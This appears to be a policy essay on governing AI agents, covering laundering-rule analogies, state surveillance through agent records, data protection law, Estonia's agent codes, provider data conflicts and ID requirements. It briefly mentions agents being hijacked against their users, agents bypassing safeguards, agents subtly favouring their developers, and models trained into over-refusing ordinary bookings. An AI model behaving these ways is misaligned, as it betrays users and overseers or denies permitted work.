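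Software can split a purchase with much less effort. An assistant that needs approval for payments above €300 could pay for the outward and return flights separately, at €200 each. It might do this simply because two single tickets were cheaper than a return, not to avoid the rule. A deployer could add up all payments for the same trip, as banks add up a customer's cash transactions over a day. But if the assistant used sub-agents at several companies, someone would have to link their payments, which would reduce privacy.

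Raising the threshold would reduce the number of reports, but investigators object. The $10,000 threshold dates from 1972 and would have been about $72,880 in 2023 if it had kept up with inflation. At that level, banks would have filed at least 90% fewer cash reports in every year since 2014, according to GAO. The IRS replies that nearly half of the investigations it opened in 2025 had a main suspect with a cash report for less than $20,000. A $20,000 threshold would have cut the number of cash reports by 65% in 2018, according to an analysis that GAO cites. Since most reports were for less than $20,000, many suspects would probably appear in one anyway. The IRS figure shows that a higher threshold would remove information from these cases, but it doesn't show how many of them would have failed without that information.

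A customer can also satisfy the paperwork without revealing who is in charge. Harbour Trading may be a shell company with no real business, set up to hide its owner. Egan and Heim recognised that such companies could get round their scheme too. They hoped a new American register of beneficial owners would reduce the risk.

The register opened in 2024, but in March 2025 FinCEN exempted about 99% of the companies that were supposed to report. Searches by the six agencies with access had already fallen sharply in October 2024 and generally stayed low, according to GAO's *Illicit Finance* (2026). FinCEN blamed lawsuits, changes to the programme and the exemption. A scheme that identifies agents by the company behind them would have the same weakness, because a fraudster could register a company, obtain a genuine legal entity identifier for it and send out agents whose credentials all pass inspection.

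Finally, the companies that must apply the rules may profit from breaking them, because launderers can be lucrative customers. Nearly every large American and western European bank has paid a fine for money-laundering violations, and in many cases the board was involved. Banks mostly ignored the American reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, when regulators did not enforce them. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000. A deployer would have a similar conflict of interest if it had to report its own agents' misconduct to a regulator or suspend a customer who paid well.

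### Which lessons carry over to agents?

The rules against money laundering work to some extent because it is difficult to move large sums without using a regulated business. Although about 335,000 companies and other filers send reports to FinCEN, regulators can examine and fine them. By contrast, nobody needs a licence to run an AI agent at home, and the owner of one computer can start a hundred copies of an agent in less time than a bank takes to open an account.

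However, the assistant that buys the €400 flight has to pay for it. The bank that issued the card has already verified the traveller's identity, so another check by the airline would add little. The bank may not know that an agent made the payment, or what the traveller had allowed it to buy. A signed permission attached to the payment could supply that information without creating another database of names. For purchases, it therefore makes sense to build on the checks banks already make. Those checks wouldn't help with an agent that fills a wiki with messages or breaks into another company's computers, since neither requires a payment.

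People can copy agents quickly, which is a reason to verify their owners instead of treating every copy as a new customer. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million software identities in companies, which found 144 for every human identity. The start-up could check the traveller once and give each copy of the assistant a short-lived credential linked to that check. This would save work, but someone who stole one identity could then get credentials for any number of agents.

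Knowing the customer also reveals less about future behaviour when the customer uses an agent. A launderer usually knows the money is criminal, but the owner of a hijacked assistant may have done nothing wrong. A spending cap limits the traveller's losses whether a criminal has taken over the assistant or it has misread the date. This is a good reason to give Loosemore's limits on actions at least as much weight as the identity checks.

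Deployers of AI agents can keep more useful records than banks can. A bank employee has to work out from a list of transfers why a customer might have sent the money, then write an explanation. A deployer can store the user's request, the agent's actions and the time of each in a form that other software can search. This could greatly reduce the 21 hours that banks say they spend on a report. But if reports take almost no work to produce, companies may send far more of them, and the authorities already leave most cash reports unopened. OpenAI's breach of the Medicare portal went unnoticed for weeks among billions of records the company itself held.

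Deployers could instead keep most records themselves and report only a short list of serious events, such as an agent making payments without permission. An investigator with an agent's ID could then ask the deployer for the records of one purchase. FinCEN already does something similar when it sends suspects' names to banks, which search their own accounts for matches. It made 1,065 such requests in the 2025 financial year and received 64,259 positive responses.

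The speed of reports may matter more than their volume. FinCEN also runs a Rapid Response Program, which helps victims of online fraud by quickly passing information to its counterparts abroad. In the 2025 financial year, people and businesses told the programme they had lost $362.6 million. Its partners froze about half of that, and $95.5 million went back to victims. These figures aren't comparable with Pol's, because the programme starts with a known theft rather than all the money criminals earn. Still, they suggest that the most useful report on an agent may come from a victim who can identify the payment and reach someone able to stop it.

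Whoever designs such a system should also decide at the start how to tell whether it works. Law enforcement agencies usually don't track whether suspicious activity reports were useful, so FinCEN can't tell banks which reports helped, according to a GAO finding reported by MeriTalk. GAO has also found that the US lacks a consistent way to track the results of its efforts against illicit finance. A rule for AI agents could require anyone who receives an incident report to record what they did with it and to share that record with the company that sent the report.

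## Could the records become a tool of state surveillance?

Banks collect their customers' details because the state tells them to. Deployers would keep activity records mainly to find out why an agent went wrong, but once the records exist, the police or a security service can ask for them too. The argument that this would create a new form of surveillance has four steps:

1. Agents take over many of the things people used to do themselves, such as booking travel, answering email and managing money.
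2. A few deployers, model providers and cloud companies run these agents and can see what they do.
3. Records of the agents' activity are therefore records of their users' lives.
4. A system built to investigate incidents thus gives the state a view of people that it never had.

Chan and colleagues themselves warned in the visibility paper that an agent's activities may be easier to monitor than a person's because they pass through the deployer, and that governments or deployers could abuse this for unjustified surveillance.

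### Testing the argument

Programming dominates the known uses of agents, and so far probably only a minority of people leave their travel, shopping and correspondence to one assistant. This part of the argument is therefore a forecast, though a reasonable one.

The claim that a few companies see most of the activity is stronger. Many travel start-ups may share one model provider, and Chan and colleagues expected deployers, the companies that run agents for others, to account for much of the activity because only they offered the most capable models. But companies don't have to keep everything they see. Some business customers have zero-retention contracts or hold the encryption keys to their own data, and people who run agents on their own hardware don't use a deployer.

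How much a record reveals about a person depends on the agent. The travel assistant's record may contain details of the traveller's health and work, but the record of an agent that checks a company's invoices reveals little about the employee who started it.

Governments can already demand bank, telephone and airline records, and many AI companies store conversations without any visibility rule, so the last step overstates what is new. Such a rule could add longer storage, a common format and a link to a verified person. All three would help investigate a mistaken booking, but they would also make it easier to search everyone's records at once. Suppose a government wants to know who travelled to the capital for a demonstration. Today it would have to combine lists from airlines, railways and hotels. With standardised records, it could ask the largest deployers for every user whose assistant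 had looked up or booked a trip there that weekend, which would include people who stayed at home.

### How purposes change

Function creep is the gradual use of a system or its data for purposes other than the one that justified it. Koops (2021), in *The Concept of Function Creep*, adds that a new use counts as function creep only when it transforms what the system does so gradually that people don't recognise it as a change that needs debate.

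Telephone records in the European Union show how this can happen. Under a 2002 directive, telecommunications companies generally had to erase or anonymise call records once they no longer needed them, although they could keep what they needed for billing. After the bombings in Madrid in 2004 and London in 2005, the EU adopted the Data Retention Directive of 2006. It required companies to keep records of who contacted whom, when and from where, but not of what they said, for six months to two years so that the authorities could use them against serious crime.

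Digital Rights Ireland, a campaign group, challenged the directive in an Irish court, and more than 11,000 people joined a case in Austria. In 2014, the Court of Justice of the European Union declared the directive invalid. It objected that the directive covered practically everyone in Europe, including people with no connection to a crime, and did not require a court or independent body to approve access.

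That did not end the practice. The British parliament passed an emergency law about three months later to continue it. In 2016, the EU court ruled that member states could not require general and indiscriminate retention of such data to fight crime, but it later allowed exceptions. In 2024, it let a French agency match names to internet addresses used to share copyrighted works, under certain conditions. European governments had defended retention as a way to fight terrorism, but some retained data could now be used in film and music piracy cases.

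Use of the US Social Security number spread over several decades. The government introduced the number in 1936 to track workers' earnings. In 1943, President Roosevelt ordered federal agencies to use it whenever they set up a new system of permanent account numbers for people. The tax authority adopted it in the early 1960s, and the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 extended it to banking. For much of this time, the cards carried a notice that they were not for identification. A federal advisory committee warned in 1973 against making the number a universal identifier, and the Privacy Act of 1974 restricted agencies' power to demand it. In 1976, Congress let states use it for taxes, welfare and driving licences. Each extension had a practical reason, usually that nearly everyone already had a number.

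During the Covid-19 pandemic, Singapore's ministers said that data from TraceTogether, an app that recorded which people had been near each other, would be used only to trace infections. In January 2021, the government told parliament that the police could obtain the data under their ordinary powers, without a new law, and had already done so in a murder investigation. After public criticism, parliament passed a law limiting police use to seven categories of serious crime.

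Agent records could become a tool of state surveillance in either of two ways. A legislature might first require them to investigate fraud, then tax evasion and then immigration offences. Or the police might use powers they already have, because nobody wrote an exception for the new records.

### What American police can demand

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches. The police generally need a warrant to search for evidence of a crime, and a judge may issue one only if there is a fair probability of finding that evidence. But under a rule called the third-party doctrine, people lose some of this protection for information they give to someone else.

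The rule began with *United States v. Miller* (1976), in which the Supreme Court held that a customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in cheques and deposit slips held by his bank. He had given them to the bank voluntarily, and so took the risk that the bank would pass them on to the government. Three years later, the Court applied the same reasoning to the telephone numbers a person had dialled. If courts extended the reasoning to agents, the Constitution would not require a warrant for the start-up's record of the traveller's requests, although a statute still might.

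In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court refused to apply the rule to records of a mobile phone's location, which it found far more revealing than bank records. It also thought people did not really share their location voluntarily, since nobody can take part in modern life without a phone.

The U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). After a man robbed a credit union in Virginia in 2019, the police obtained a warrant for Google's location data on every phone within 150 metres around that time. Google eventually gave them three names, including Okello Chatrie's. On June 29, six of the nine justices held that obtaining his data was a search, even though the data covered only two hours. Five of them agreed on the reasoning.

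Much of that reasoning applies to a personal AI assistant. The Court compared Google's location records to emails, documents and calendars, which users regard as their own even when a company stores them. Google received the data because of how its service worked, not because users wanted the company to see it. The traveller's instructions to an assistant are similar, and can reveal at least as much.

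Other records of the same purchase may have less protection. The bank's entry for €400 looks like the records in *Miller*, and an airline's list of agent identifiers and times resembles a list of dialled numbers. According to TeachPrivacy, a legal blog, the distinction between a user's own records and a company's might play a big role in future cases. If so, a conversation the traveller can reread would have a stronger claim to protection than a log the start-up keeps only for investigators. The blog also points to a weakness in the ruling: telephones and banks were already indispensable when the Court refused to protect their records.

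Lawyers disagree about how far the Chatrie ruling reaches. Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, think it ends the third-party doctrine for digital services that store sensitive information on a user's behalf. Stevens & Lee's *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy* treats as unsettled whether and how the doctrine applies to digital information. Until a court decides a case about agent records, it is safer to assume that the question is still open for them.

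A warrant might not protect the traveller much either, depending on what it allows. The Google warrant was for a reverse search, in which the police start with a place and find the people who were there. Laperruque and Ringrose list reverse searches of AI prompts among the techniques the Court left unregulated. If the police asked a deployer for everyone whose assistant had booked a trip to the demonstration, they might receive 3,000 names while looking for 12 people who broke windows.

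The Google warrant also shows a weakness of pseudonyms. Google first supplied data without names, and the police then narrowed the list in two stages and received names at the end. A judge had approved the whole process in advance, but the warrant gave officers very little guidance on whom to identify. The Supreme Court left a lower court to decide whether this was lawful. A rule that only the deployer can match 8c41f7 to the traveller would have the same weakness unless a judge had to approve that step separately.

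American agencies sometimes avoid warrants by buying data from brokers. Laperruque and Ringrose argue that *Chatrie* undermines the legal case for these purchases, but the Court did not rule on them. Shops that sell records of agents' visits, as in the earlier example of commercial tracking, could therefore end up supplying the state too.

### What European law limits

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also limits what personal data companies may collect. Under its purpose limitation principle, they must collect the data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes and may not later process it in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. Under its data minimisation principle, they may process only the data necessary for those purposes.

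The start-up could therefore keep what it needs to investigate errors, but not every conversation for years in case one proves useful. Chan and colleagues noted that a log may count as personal data when, for example, the agent can access files that identify people.

These principles restrain companies more than legislatures. The GDPR lets the EU and its member states restrict many of its protections by law to fight crime or protect national security, provided the restriction is necessary and proportionate. Courts can review whether a restriction meets that test, but the law may stand for years first. The EU court struck down the Data Retention Directive eight years after its adoption.

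The United Kingdom kept similar principles after it left the EU. Its data protection authority, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has been working out how they apply to agents. According to Turner in *New ICO Report Urges Caution on Agentic AI*, the ICO warned in an earlier report that agents might process more personal information than necessary.

On October 8, 2026, the ICO announced that ten large AI developers, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, had changed how they handle personal data or promised to. Heaton (2026) reports in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?* that the commitments cover clearer explanations of how companies use personal data in training and better ways for people to exercise their rights. The ICO had also contacted several developers after reports that agents were bypassing safeguards.

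The ICO's call for evidence on agents closed on November 20. The answers will feed into a statutory code on AI and automated decisions (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). The six themes include security, logging and who counts as the controller, the party legally responsible for deciding how and why to use personal data. The ICO's 30 requests covered tamper-evident logs and agent IDs with six parts, according to *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20* (Rijo, 2026).

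The inquiry covers how companies treat personal data, not what the police may demand. It still affects surveillance, because the police cannot obtain a record that no company kept. But a data protection authority that wants companies to prove what their agents did may lead them to store more. The future code will be more useful if it specifies which details a log should leave out and when companies must delete the rest.

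### Estonia's agent codes

Estonia may be the first country to register agents under their users' names. *Estonia to give AI agents their own ID numbers* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government announced in June 2026 that it would give agents identification numbers, so that people would not have to hand a bot their entire digital identity. *Built for Delegation* (Ilves, 2026) explains that the plan extends Estonia's existing systems for proving who people are and letting others act for them. Some newspapers mistook it for a plan to give software legal rights.

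Estonia's draft law would let a person register an additional "agent code". A shared register would link the code to the person, and the authorities could use it to check on whose behalf an agent was acting. The government first wanted to let companies register too, and to allow each person several agents. According to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026), it has since limited the plan to individuals, with one agent each, and will assess how that works before considering further steps.

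Liina Vahtras, the minister of economy and industry, justified the plan with an example similar to the traveller's. Agents can already find cheap flights, choose a seat and pay, but users may give them card details to do so, which creates a security risk. She said the codes would help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name, without giving agents identities of their own.

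Cybernetica, an IT company that helped design Estonia's digital government, sent 11 pages of objections. It called the draft incomplete, contradictory and potentially dangerous, and advised ministries not to approve it as written. Arne Ansper, a development manager there, argued that registering an agent does not make it secure. The agent would also need to be able to prove its identity and sign documents as securely as a person with an Estonian ID card can. Giving broad powers to agents with weaker protection could lower the security of the whole system.

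Only the State Chancellery approved the draft by the deadline, and none of the ministries did. The cabinet still approved a bill on November 12 that would amend the Public Information Act, according to *Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026).

The reported objections concern security, but the design also matters for surveillance. A list that pairs codes with people does not alone show what they do, but the authorities could use it to trace people's activity if airlines, pharmacies and public offices stored the code with every visit. If each person had only one code, that code would work much like a second national identity number, and the authorities could collect the person's records from any service that had kept it. The Chinese identity system at least splits the link between an agent and its owner across two agencies.

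The register's purpose is also unclear. The June reports emphasised protecting a person's digital identity, while Aldane (2026), in *Estonia set to be first country to create digital identities*, described the aim as tracking decisions made by AI. Vahtras later stressed telling people from machines. A simple mark showing that an agent is present would let a website do that without a register of names. Purpose limitation restricts little if the law allows all of these aims, so the final text should state which one justifies looking up a person.

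Estonia does have an unusual safeguard, a data tracker that lets people see which state agencies have viewed their information. Daily Baltic's *Estonia moves to expand data tracker to 300 databases* (2026) reports that the tracker covers 22 databases, whose owners take part voluntarily, and has exposed several cases of misuse and a cyberattack. If parliament agrees, the tracker will cover about 300 databases, including some used by the police and the Internal Security Service. People under surveillance would learn of it only after the proceedings had ended. If the tracker included the agent register, the traveller could see who had looked up their code and challenge an unjustified search.

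### Which safeguards would last?

A government that promises restraint can lose an election, and its successor will inherit the records. The main safeguards differ in how far they would bind that successor:

| Safeguard | Does it bind a later government? | What the government could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose limit in an ordinary statute | Only until parliament changes it | Amend the law, or rely on another one if the limit has gaps |
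| Warrant required by a constitution | Yes, unless courts reinterpret it or the country amends it | Seek broad warrants or buy data |
| Warrant required by an ordinary statute | Only until parliament changes it | Remove or weaken the requirement |
| Deletion date | Yes, for records already deleted | Require longer storage from then on |
| Public count of government requests | No | Forbid or delay publication |
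| Records held only by users | Partly, because no central copy exists | Seize devices, or require companies to keep a copy |
| Independent trustee | No | Obtain a court order or change the law |

The wording of a purpose limit makes a large difference. Singapore's promise failed because the police's general powers covered the data. Germany dealt with this problem in its truck toll law, which since a 2004 amendment has barred the authorities from seizing toll data under any other law. A later parliament can repeal such a ban, but only openly, which makes it harder to expand the use of the data gradually.

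Public counts can show that a practice is spreading, though they can't stop a search. Google reported 982 American geofence warrants, the kind used in the Virginia case, in 2018 and 11,554 in 2020. Companies in the United States are allowed to report secret national security demands only in broad ranges, so the counts are least precise for the demands that outsiders otherwise know least about.

Chan and colleagues suggested data trusts, in which users or representatives accountable to them would decide how others may use the data. A trustee could refuse informal requests and challenge excessive ones in court, which a small start-up might not do. However, a trust that held records from many deployers would give the state a single place to search. The records would be safer if they stayed with different companies while the trustee controlled the keys.

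Keeping records on users' devices is a stronger protection. Google now stores location history this way, so it no longer has the kind of data that the police obtained in the *Chatrie* case. The police can still seize one suspect's phone, but Google can't search every user's location history for them. In the assistant's case, the traveller's phone could hold the complete record of the €400 purchase, while the start-up kept only the final code of the record's hash chain. In a dispute, the traveller could hand over the record to be checked against that code.

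Storing the record only on the user's phone works when the user wants an investigation. A fraudster would delete the record, and a traveller who lost the phone would lose the evidence. For these cases, the start-up could keep a short, encrypted copy of payments and delete it after the trip. A later government could order the start-up to keep new records for longer, but could not recover those already deleted.

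## What would model providers learn about their business customers?

The police would have to ask for most activity records, but a model provider receives much of the same information just by running the model. The travel start-up built its assistant on another company's model, so travellers' requests pass through that company's computers. If the provider also sells its own travel assistant, it supplies the start-up's most important component while competing with it for customers.

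### What passes through the provider

A model doesn't normally retain earlier requests, so at each step the start-up's software sends it the standing instructions, a description of every available tool and the conversation so far. The model returns either text or a call to a tool, such as a flight search. The software runs the search and sends back the result.

The provider could work out from this traffic how the start-up words its instructions, which booking services it uses, which features travellers like and where the assistant fails. It already has to count the requests to bill for them. It doesn't see the commission that airlines pay the start-up, or any work the start-up gives to another company's model. It may also be unable to tell which requests belong to the same booking, as Anthropic found with its own customers.

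Visibility rules could fill some of these gaps. Chan and colleagues suggested that the information attached to an agent's identifier could even include the goals its user had set. If the provider had to hold this information and the activity records, it would learn much more:

| Information | What the provider may have now | What a rule could add | What a competitor could learn from it |
|---|---|---|---|
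| Stored activity | Requests from the past 30 days | Records going back months or years | Which features grew and which failed |
| Users | A code chosen by the start-up | A link to a verified person | Which travellers also use the provider's own agent |
| Purpose | Whatever the requests reveal | A label for each task, such as "family holiday" | Which kinds of trip are most popular |
| Incidents | Failed tool calls | A history of errors and their causes | Weaknesses to avoid or to mention in advertising |

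None of this follows if the start-up keeps the records itself. But a rule that required "the deployer" to keep them, without saying which company that meant, could leave the task to the provider.

### How could the provider use what it knows?

If group bookings grew from 2% to 30% of the start-up's requests in three months, the provider could add group bookings to its own travel agent. The provider could have found the feature by trying the start-up's assistant, but it couldn't have learned how popular the feature was. It might also notice that the start-up had written thousands of lines of instructions for this one model, conclude that switching would be difficult, and refuse the start-up a discount.

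The provider could favour its own agent even without any records. It could give that agent a new model months before the start-up gets it, or have its chatbot recommend that agent to anyone planning a holiday. Chan and colleagues warned that agents could subtly benefit their developers, and compared this with self-preferencing, in which large online platforms favour their own products.

Providers can study their customers' traffic, as Anthropic did for its usage figures, which it published as totals. But no model provider is known to have used a customer's activity records to copy that customer's product or set that customer's price, and the known disputes are about access.

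In June 2025, the chief executive of Windsurf, which makes programming tools, said Anthropic had cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude models with less than five days' notice. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and also mentioned a shortage of computing power. Anthropic sells a programming agent that competes with Windsurf.

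About two months later, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's own access to Claude. It said OpenAI's technical staff had broken its terms, which forbid customers from using Claude to build competing products. OpenAI replied that AI companies routinely test each other's models.

These cases show that a provider may restrict a customer that competes with it, but they do not show that Anthropic used either company's records to develop a product. More detailed records could make such restrictions easier to enforce, because a provider could see more of what each customer was building.

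### What do contracts promise?

By the time of the visibility paper, companies that serve language models had begun to assure business customers of confidentiality. Chan and colleagues list promises not to train any AI system on customers' data, to keep the data in the customer's own part of the cloud, and to let customers delete logs. OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard business terms also exclude training on customers' data unless the customer agrees.

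A promise not to train on data leaves other uses open, such as having an analyst count how often the start-up's assistant books groups. A 30-day storage limit may not help if the provider can keep the count after it deletes the requests. To protect itself, the start-up would need a clause that forbids the provider from using the start-up's data, including totals, for competing products.

Providers commonly allow staff to read requests that their systems flag as possible abuse. Anthropic also generally keeps data from its strongest models for 30 days for safety reasons, so a start-up that wants the best model may have to expose more of its data to a competitor.

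### The case against Amazon

Amazon sells products on the marketplace it runs for independent sellers. In a press release, *Antitrust* (2020), the European Commission set out its preliminary view that Amazon had used sellers' confidential data to compete with them, including their revenue, units shipped and how many people looked at their offers. Amazon could see these figures for every seller, while each seller could see them only for its own products.

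According to the European Commission's decision closing the case, *Cases AT.40462* (2022), Amazon fed sellers' figures into automated systems that helped decide which products it should start or stop selling, what to charge and how much stock to order. It also used the figures to find successful sellers and invite them to become its suppliers. Each year, hundreds of sellers on each European site accepted and stopped selling there directly.

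Two details are especially relevant to model providers. First, Amazon's systems typically worked with aggregated data, which could still harm sellers. Second, Amazon's internal policy limited employees' use of confidential information to what their jobs required, but every employee in the retail and marketplace businesses technically had access to the central system that held individual sellers' data.

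Amazon disagreed with the preliminary findings but offered commitments, which the Commission made binding in December 2022 without deciding whether Amazon had broken the law. Amazon promised not to let its employees or software use sellers' non-public data in its competing retail business. The promise covers raw, processed, anonymised and aggregated data, and lasts five and a half years.

The first version of Amazon's commitments relied mainly on the promise itself and an independent trustee to monitor it. Some commenters asked for access controls or separate databases. The final version requires Amazon to audit and monitor its retail arm's access to the data, and lets sellers complain to the trustee. If Amazon breaks its commitments, it faces a daily penalty of 5% of its average daily turnover.

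The Commission relied on a law against abuse of a dominant position. It estimated that Amazon had held at least half of the relevant markets in Germany, France and Spain since 2016 or earlier. Several companies sell leading AI models, so dominance might be harder to show. The case also took almost three and a half years from the formal opening of the investigation, and a small travel company could go out of business in that time.

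### Does the EU's newer ban cover model providers?

The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) avoids some of that delay by setting rules in advance for "gatekeepers", large companies that the Commission designates for particular services. A gatekeeper may not use non-public data from its business users to compete with them. The ban covers aggregated data and data from the business users' customers, so it would apply to both the start-up's tool lists and the travellers' requests.

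However, the ban doesn't apply to model providers as such. The Act lists ten kinds of service, including cloud computing and virtual assistants, but not AI models. A chatbot that books flights might count as a virtual assistant, but the Commission would have to designate it. Selling a model to other businesses is also a different service.

The ban comes closest to covering model providers in the case of cloud companies that also offer models. *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud Markets* (Kirkwood, 2026) reports that the Commission designated Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure on December 8, 2026, making them the first cloud services to come under the Act. They have six months to comply, and fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover. The Commission argued that heavy investment in AI services was reinforcing the features that make it hard for customers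 to leave.

It is unclear whether a model that AWS or Azure hosts counts as part of the cloud service. The ban also covers services provided together with a designated one, which is a good argument for including hosted models. If that argument succeeds, Microsoft could not use the start-up's requests to improve a competing travel agent. But if the start-up used another developer's model through Azure, the ban would apply to Microsoft but not to that developer. A start-up that bought directly from a developer with no designated service would have no protection under the Act.

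The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, objects that companies don't rely on cloud services to reach European consumers. The travel start-up does rely on one, because travellers can't use its assistant when the cloud service is down. The objection is stronger for a bank that uses an agent only for its own paperwork. The Act protects the data of companies that use a service to supply others, so the bank's internal agent might fall outside the ban.

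The rules may still change. The Commission is investigating whether the Act suits cloud services. Its competition chief, Teresa Ribera, has signalled more investigations into AI and the cloud, according to The News International's *EU plans further AI, cloud services scrutiny under DMA* (2026).

### Can providers detect misuse without spying on competitors?

Providers have a good reason to compare requests from different customers. An attacker could open accounts with 20 companies and ask each one's agent for a harmless-looking piece of the same scam. If all 20 use the same model, its provider may be the only company able to detect the scam. A rule against comparing customers' requests would protect the start-up's secrets, but it would also help hide the scam.

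Staff who look for scams don't need the same information as staff who design an AI travel agent, so the provider could let its safety staff search the data and deny access to its product staff. Amazon's experience suggests that a written policy isn't enough. The provider should also block product staff technically, record every search and let an outsider check those records.

Some information will still pass from safety staff to the rest of the company. If safety staff discover that the model often confuses dates, the provider should fix the problem, which would improve both the start-up's assistant and the provider's own. It would be different if the product team received a list of the start-up's most frequent errors and used it in a sales campaign. An auditor could distinguish these cases more easily if safety staff had to write down what they passed on and why.

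The start-up could instead keep the long-term records and hand over the relevant part when something goes wrong. The provider wouldn't build up years of history, though it would still see each request as it arrives. This arrangement works badly if the start-up is running the scam, because it could delete the evidence.

An independent custodian could hold the records instead, run searches that both companies had agreed to, and send the provider only the warnings. It could also compare records from several providers to catch an attacker who used more than one model. The data trusts that Chan and colleagues suggested as protection against surveillance could do this job. But somebody would have to pay for the custodian, and it might respond too slowly to stop an attack in progress.

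Aggregate reports are enough for a regulator that wants to know how many agents book travel, but they can't identify an attacker. They may also reveal how much business a customer does. If a provider has three travel customers, with 90,000, 4,000 and 1,000 bookings a month, a published total of 95,000 comes close to the largest customer's figure. The provider should publish a total only when it covers enough customers and no single customer dominates it.

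For an assistant that buys €400 flights, it is probably best for the start-up to keep the full record and for the provider to hold recent requests briefly, for safety work only. The start-up could send a code for each traveller instead of a name. The provider could then notice that one user had made 500 suspicious requests and ask the start-up to investigate. It would be less likely to notice the same person using another company's agent. That limitation is acceptable for ordinary purchases, but perhaps not for agents that can order dangerous chemicals.

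### What deployers can't see

The start-up also needs information that only the provider has. Suppose the provider updates the model, and the share of bookings with a wrong date then rises from 1% to 4%. The start-up's records would show the errors but not what had changed in the model. It might spend weeks rewriting its instructions to fix a fault caused by the update.

Ezell and colleagues cite research in which targeted edits to a model also made it worse at several standard tests. They also note that training a model to refuse malicious requests can make it refuse too much, so the assistant might turn down ordinary bookings. Edits and training of this kind belong in the change log Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep.

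The Digital Markets Act would help only a little. It entitles business users to continuous, free access to data from their own use of a gatekeeper's service, although they need end users' consent for personal data. If hosted models are covered, the start-up could demand a copy of its own traffic, but not an explanation of how the provider had retrained the model.

Providers could notify customers of updates and keep the old version available for a while, so the start-up could run the same bookings on both and compare the results. Providers have legitimate reasons to keep their training methods secret from customers, some of whom compete with them, so an independent investigator could examine the provider's change log and tell the start-up only whether the update had probably caused the errors. The two companies would need to know that before settling which of them should pay for the wrong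 tickets.

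## Would identity requirements shut out rivals and self-run agents?

The travel start-up can negotiate a contract with its model provider, but it has no contract with most of the websites its assistant visits. Any of those sites could block agents without a recognised ID. If enough did, the start-up would need an ID to stay in business, even though no law required one.

### How an optional ID becomes compulsory

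Something similar happened with websites. HTTPS became the norm without central enforcement, partly because browser and search engine companies pressed for it, as Chan and colleagues recount in the IDs paper. Once popular browsers warned people about unencrypted connections, an online shop without a certificate risked losing customers.

Chan and colleagues expect agents to face pressure to carry IDs. Governments could require banks to ask for IDs when agents move large sums. Websites could offer a fast, reliable connection only to agents with IDs, and restrict any other visitor that fails a CAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from software. Large companies could avoid agents without IDs.

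Each of these decisions may be reasonable. A bank might want an ID for payments above €300, the airline might copy the bank to avoid disputed charges, and the hotel might use the same booking software as the airline. Together, these decisions would stop the traveller's assistant from arranging a weekend away without an ID. Agents with IDs might also come to deal mostly with each other, because they can check each other's identity. Chan and colleagues warn that agents outside such a network could be severely disadvantaged, so users might have no choice but to accept the privacy risks of an ID. People have little say over companies' ID requirements, because they can't vote out a company as they can a government that passes a bad law.

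### Who would lose access?

For a small deployer, the main problem is fixed costs. Suppose certifying an assistant costs €20,000 a year. That adds €10 to each booking for a start-up that makes 2,000 bookings a year, and one cent for a company that makes two million. Airlines that judge agents by their record would also have years of data on the large company's agent and none on the start-up's, which can't build a record until airlines admit it.

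According to Chan and colleagues, people who run an open model at home could be locked out of services or forced to use a deployer. Using a deployer would defeat the purpose for people who run the model at home to keep their medical details away from companies. They could instead buy a domain name, publish their keys there and sign their agent's requests with Web Bot Auth. But every shop the agent visited could recognise that address, because it would belong to one household rather than being shared by thousands of customers, as a company's is.

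A third person might lose access because of language. Suppose the traveller's grandmother speaks a minority language that the certified agents handle badly, and they book "the day after tomorrow" as tomorrow. Volunteers have trained an open model that handles the language well, but they can't afford certification. She has to choose between that model and a certified agent that airlines trust but that gets the date wrong. She couldn't learn about this problem from the certificate if the auditors had tested the agent only in English. Chan and colleagues note that it can be difficult to tell whether test results hold in other settings.

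### Is an agent just the user's tool?

The main argument against these requirements is that an AI assistant is like other software people use on websites. A traveller may let a browser fill in their address and card number on an airline's website. An assistant that follows the traveller's instructions does more of the work, but it is still the traveller's tool. On this view, a site that admits the traveller should also admit the assistant, without requiring it to identify itself.

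Perplexity, the maker of the Comet browser, has defended a strong version of this view. "Your AI assistant must be indistinguishable from you," it wrote in a post quoted in Shopifreaks' *Amazon sues Perplexity over its Comet browser*. It added that companies have no right to discriminate against users because of the AI they choose. Shopifreaks objected that a shop may decide whom it deals with. This is a stronger objection than its other one, that AI has no rights, because Perplexity was claiming a right for users.

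The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, joined Mozilla and three other organisations in supporting Perplexity in court. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation, Alliance for Responsible Data Collection* (2026) warns that if websites could use hacking law to block the tools their visitors use, they could forbid password managers and the screen readers that blind people rely on. In 2020, Facebook threatened the developers of a browser that let people customise how they used its site.

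One example in the brief, which is about hacking law and doesn't discuss agent IDs, is a good argument against requiring agents to announce themselves. Researchers used automated browsers to send booking requests to Airbnb hosts, and found that guests with distinctively African American names were 16% less likely to be accepted than identical guests with distinctively white names. If the software had announced itself, the hosts could have treated the requests differently and the test would have failed.

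Website operators reply that they bear the costs of agents' activity. A person might compare ten flights before buying one, while an agent could check 500 fares every hour. If 10,000 travellers ran such agents, an airline would receive five million requests an hour, most of which would not lead to a sale. The airline also has to deal with fraud and mistaken bookings. An agent may be hijacked into doing things its user never asked for, so it is less dependable than a browser that fills in an address.

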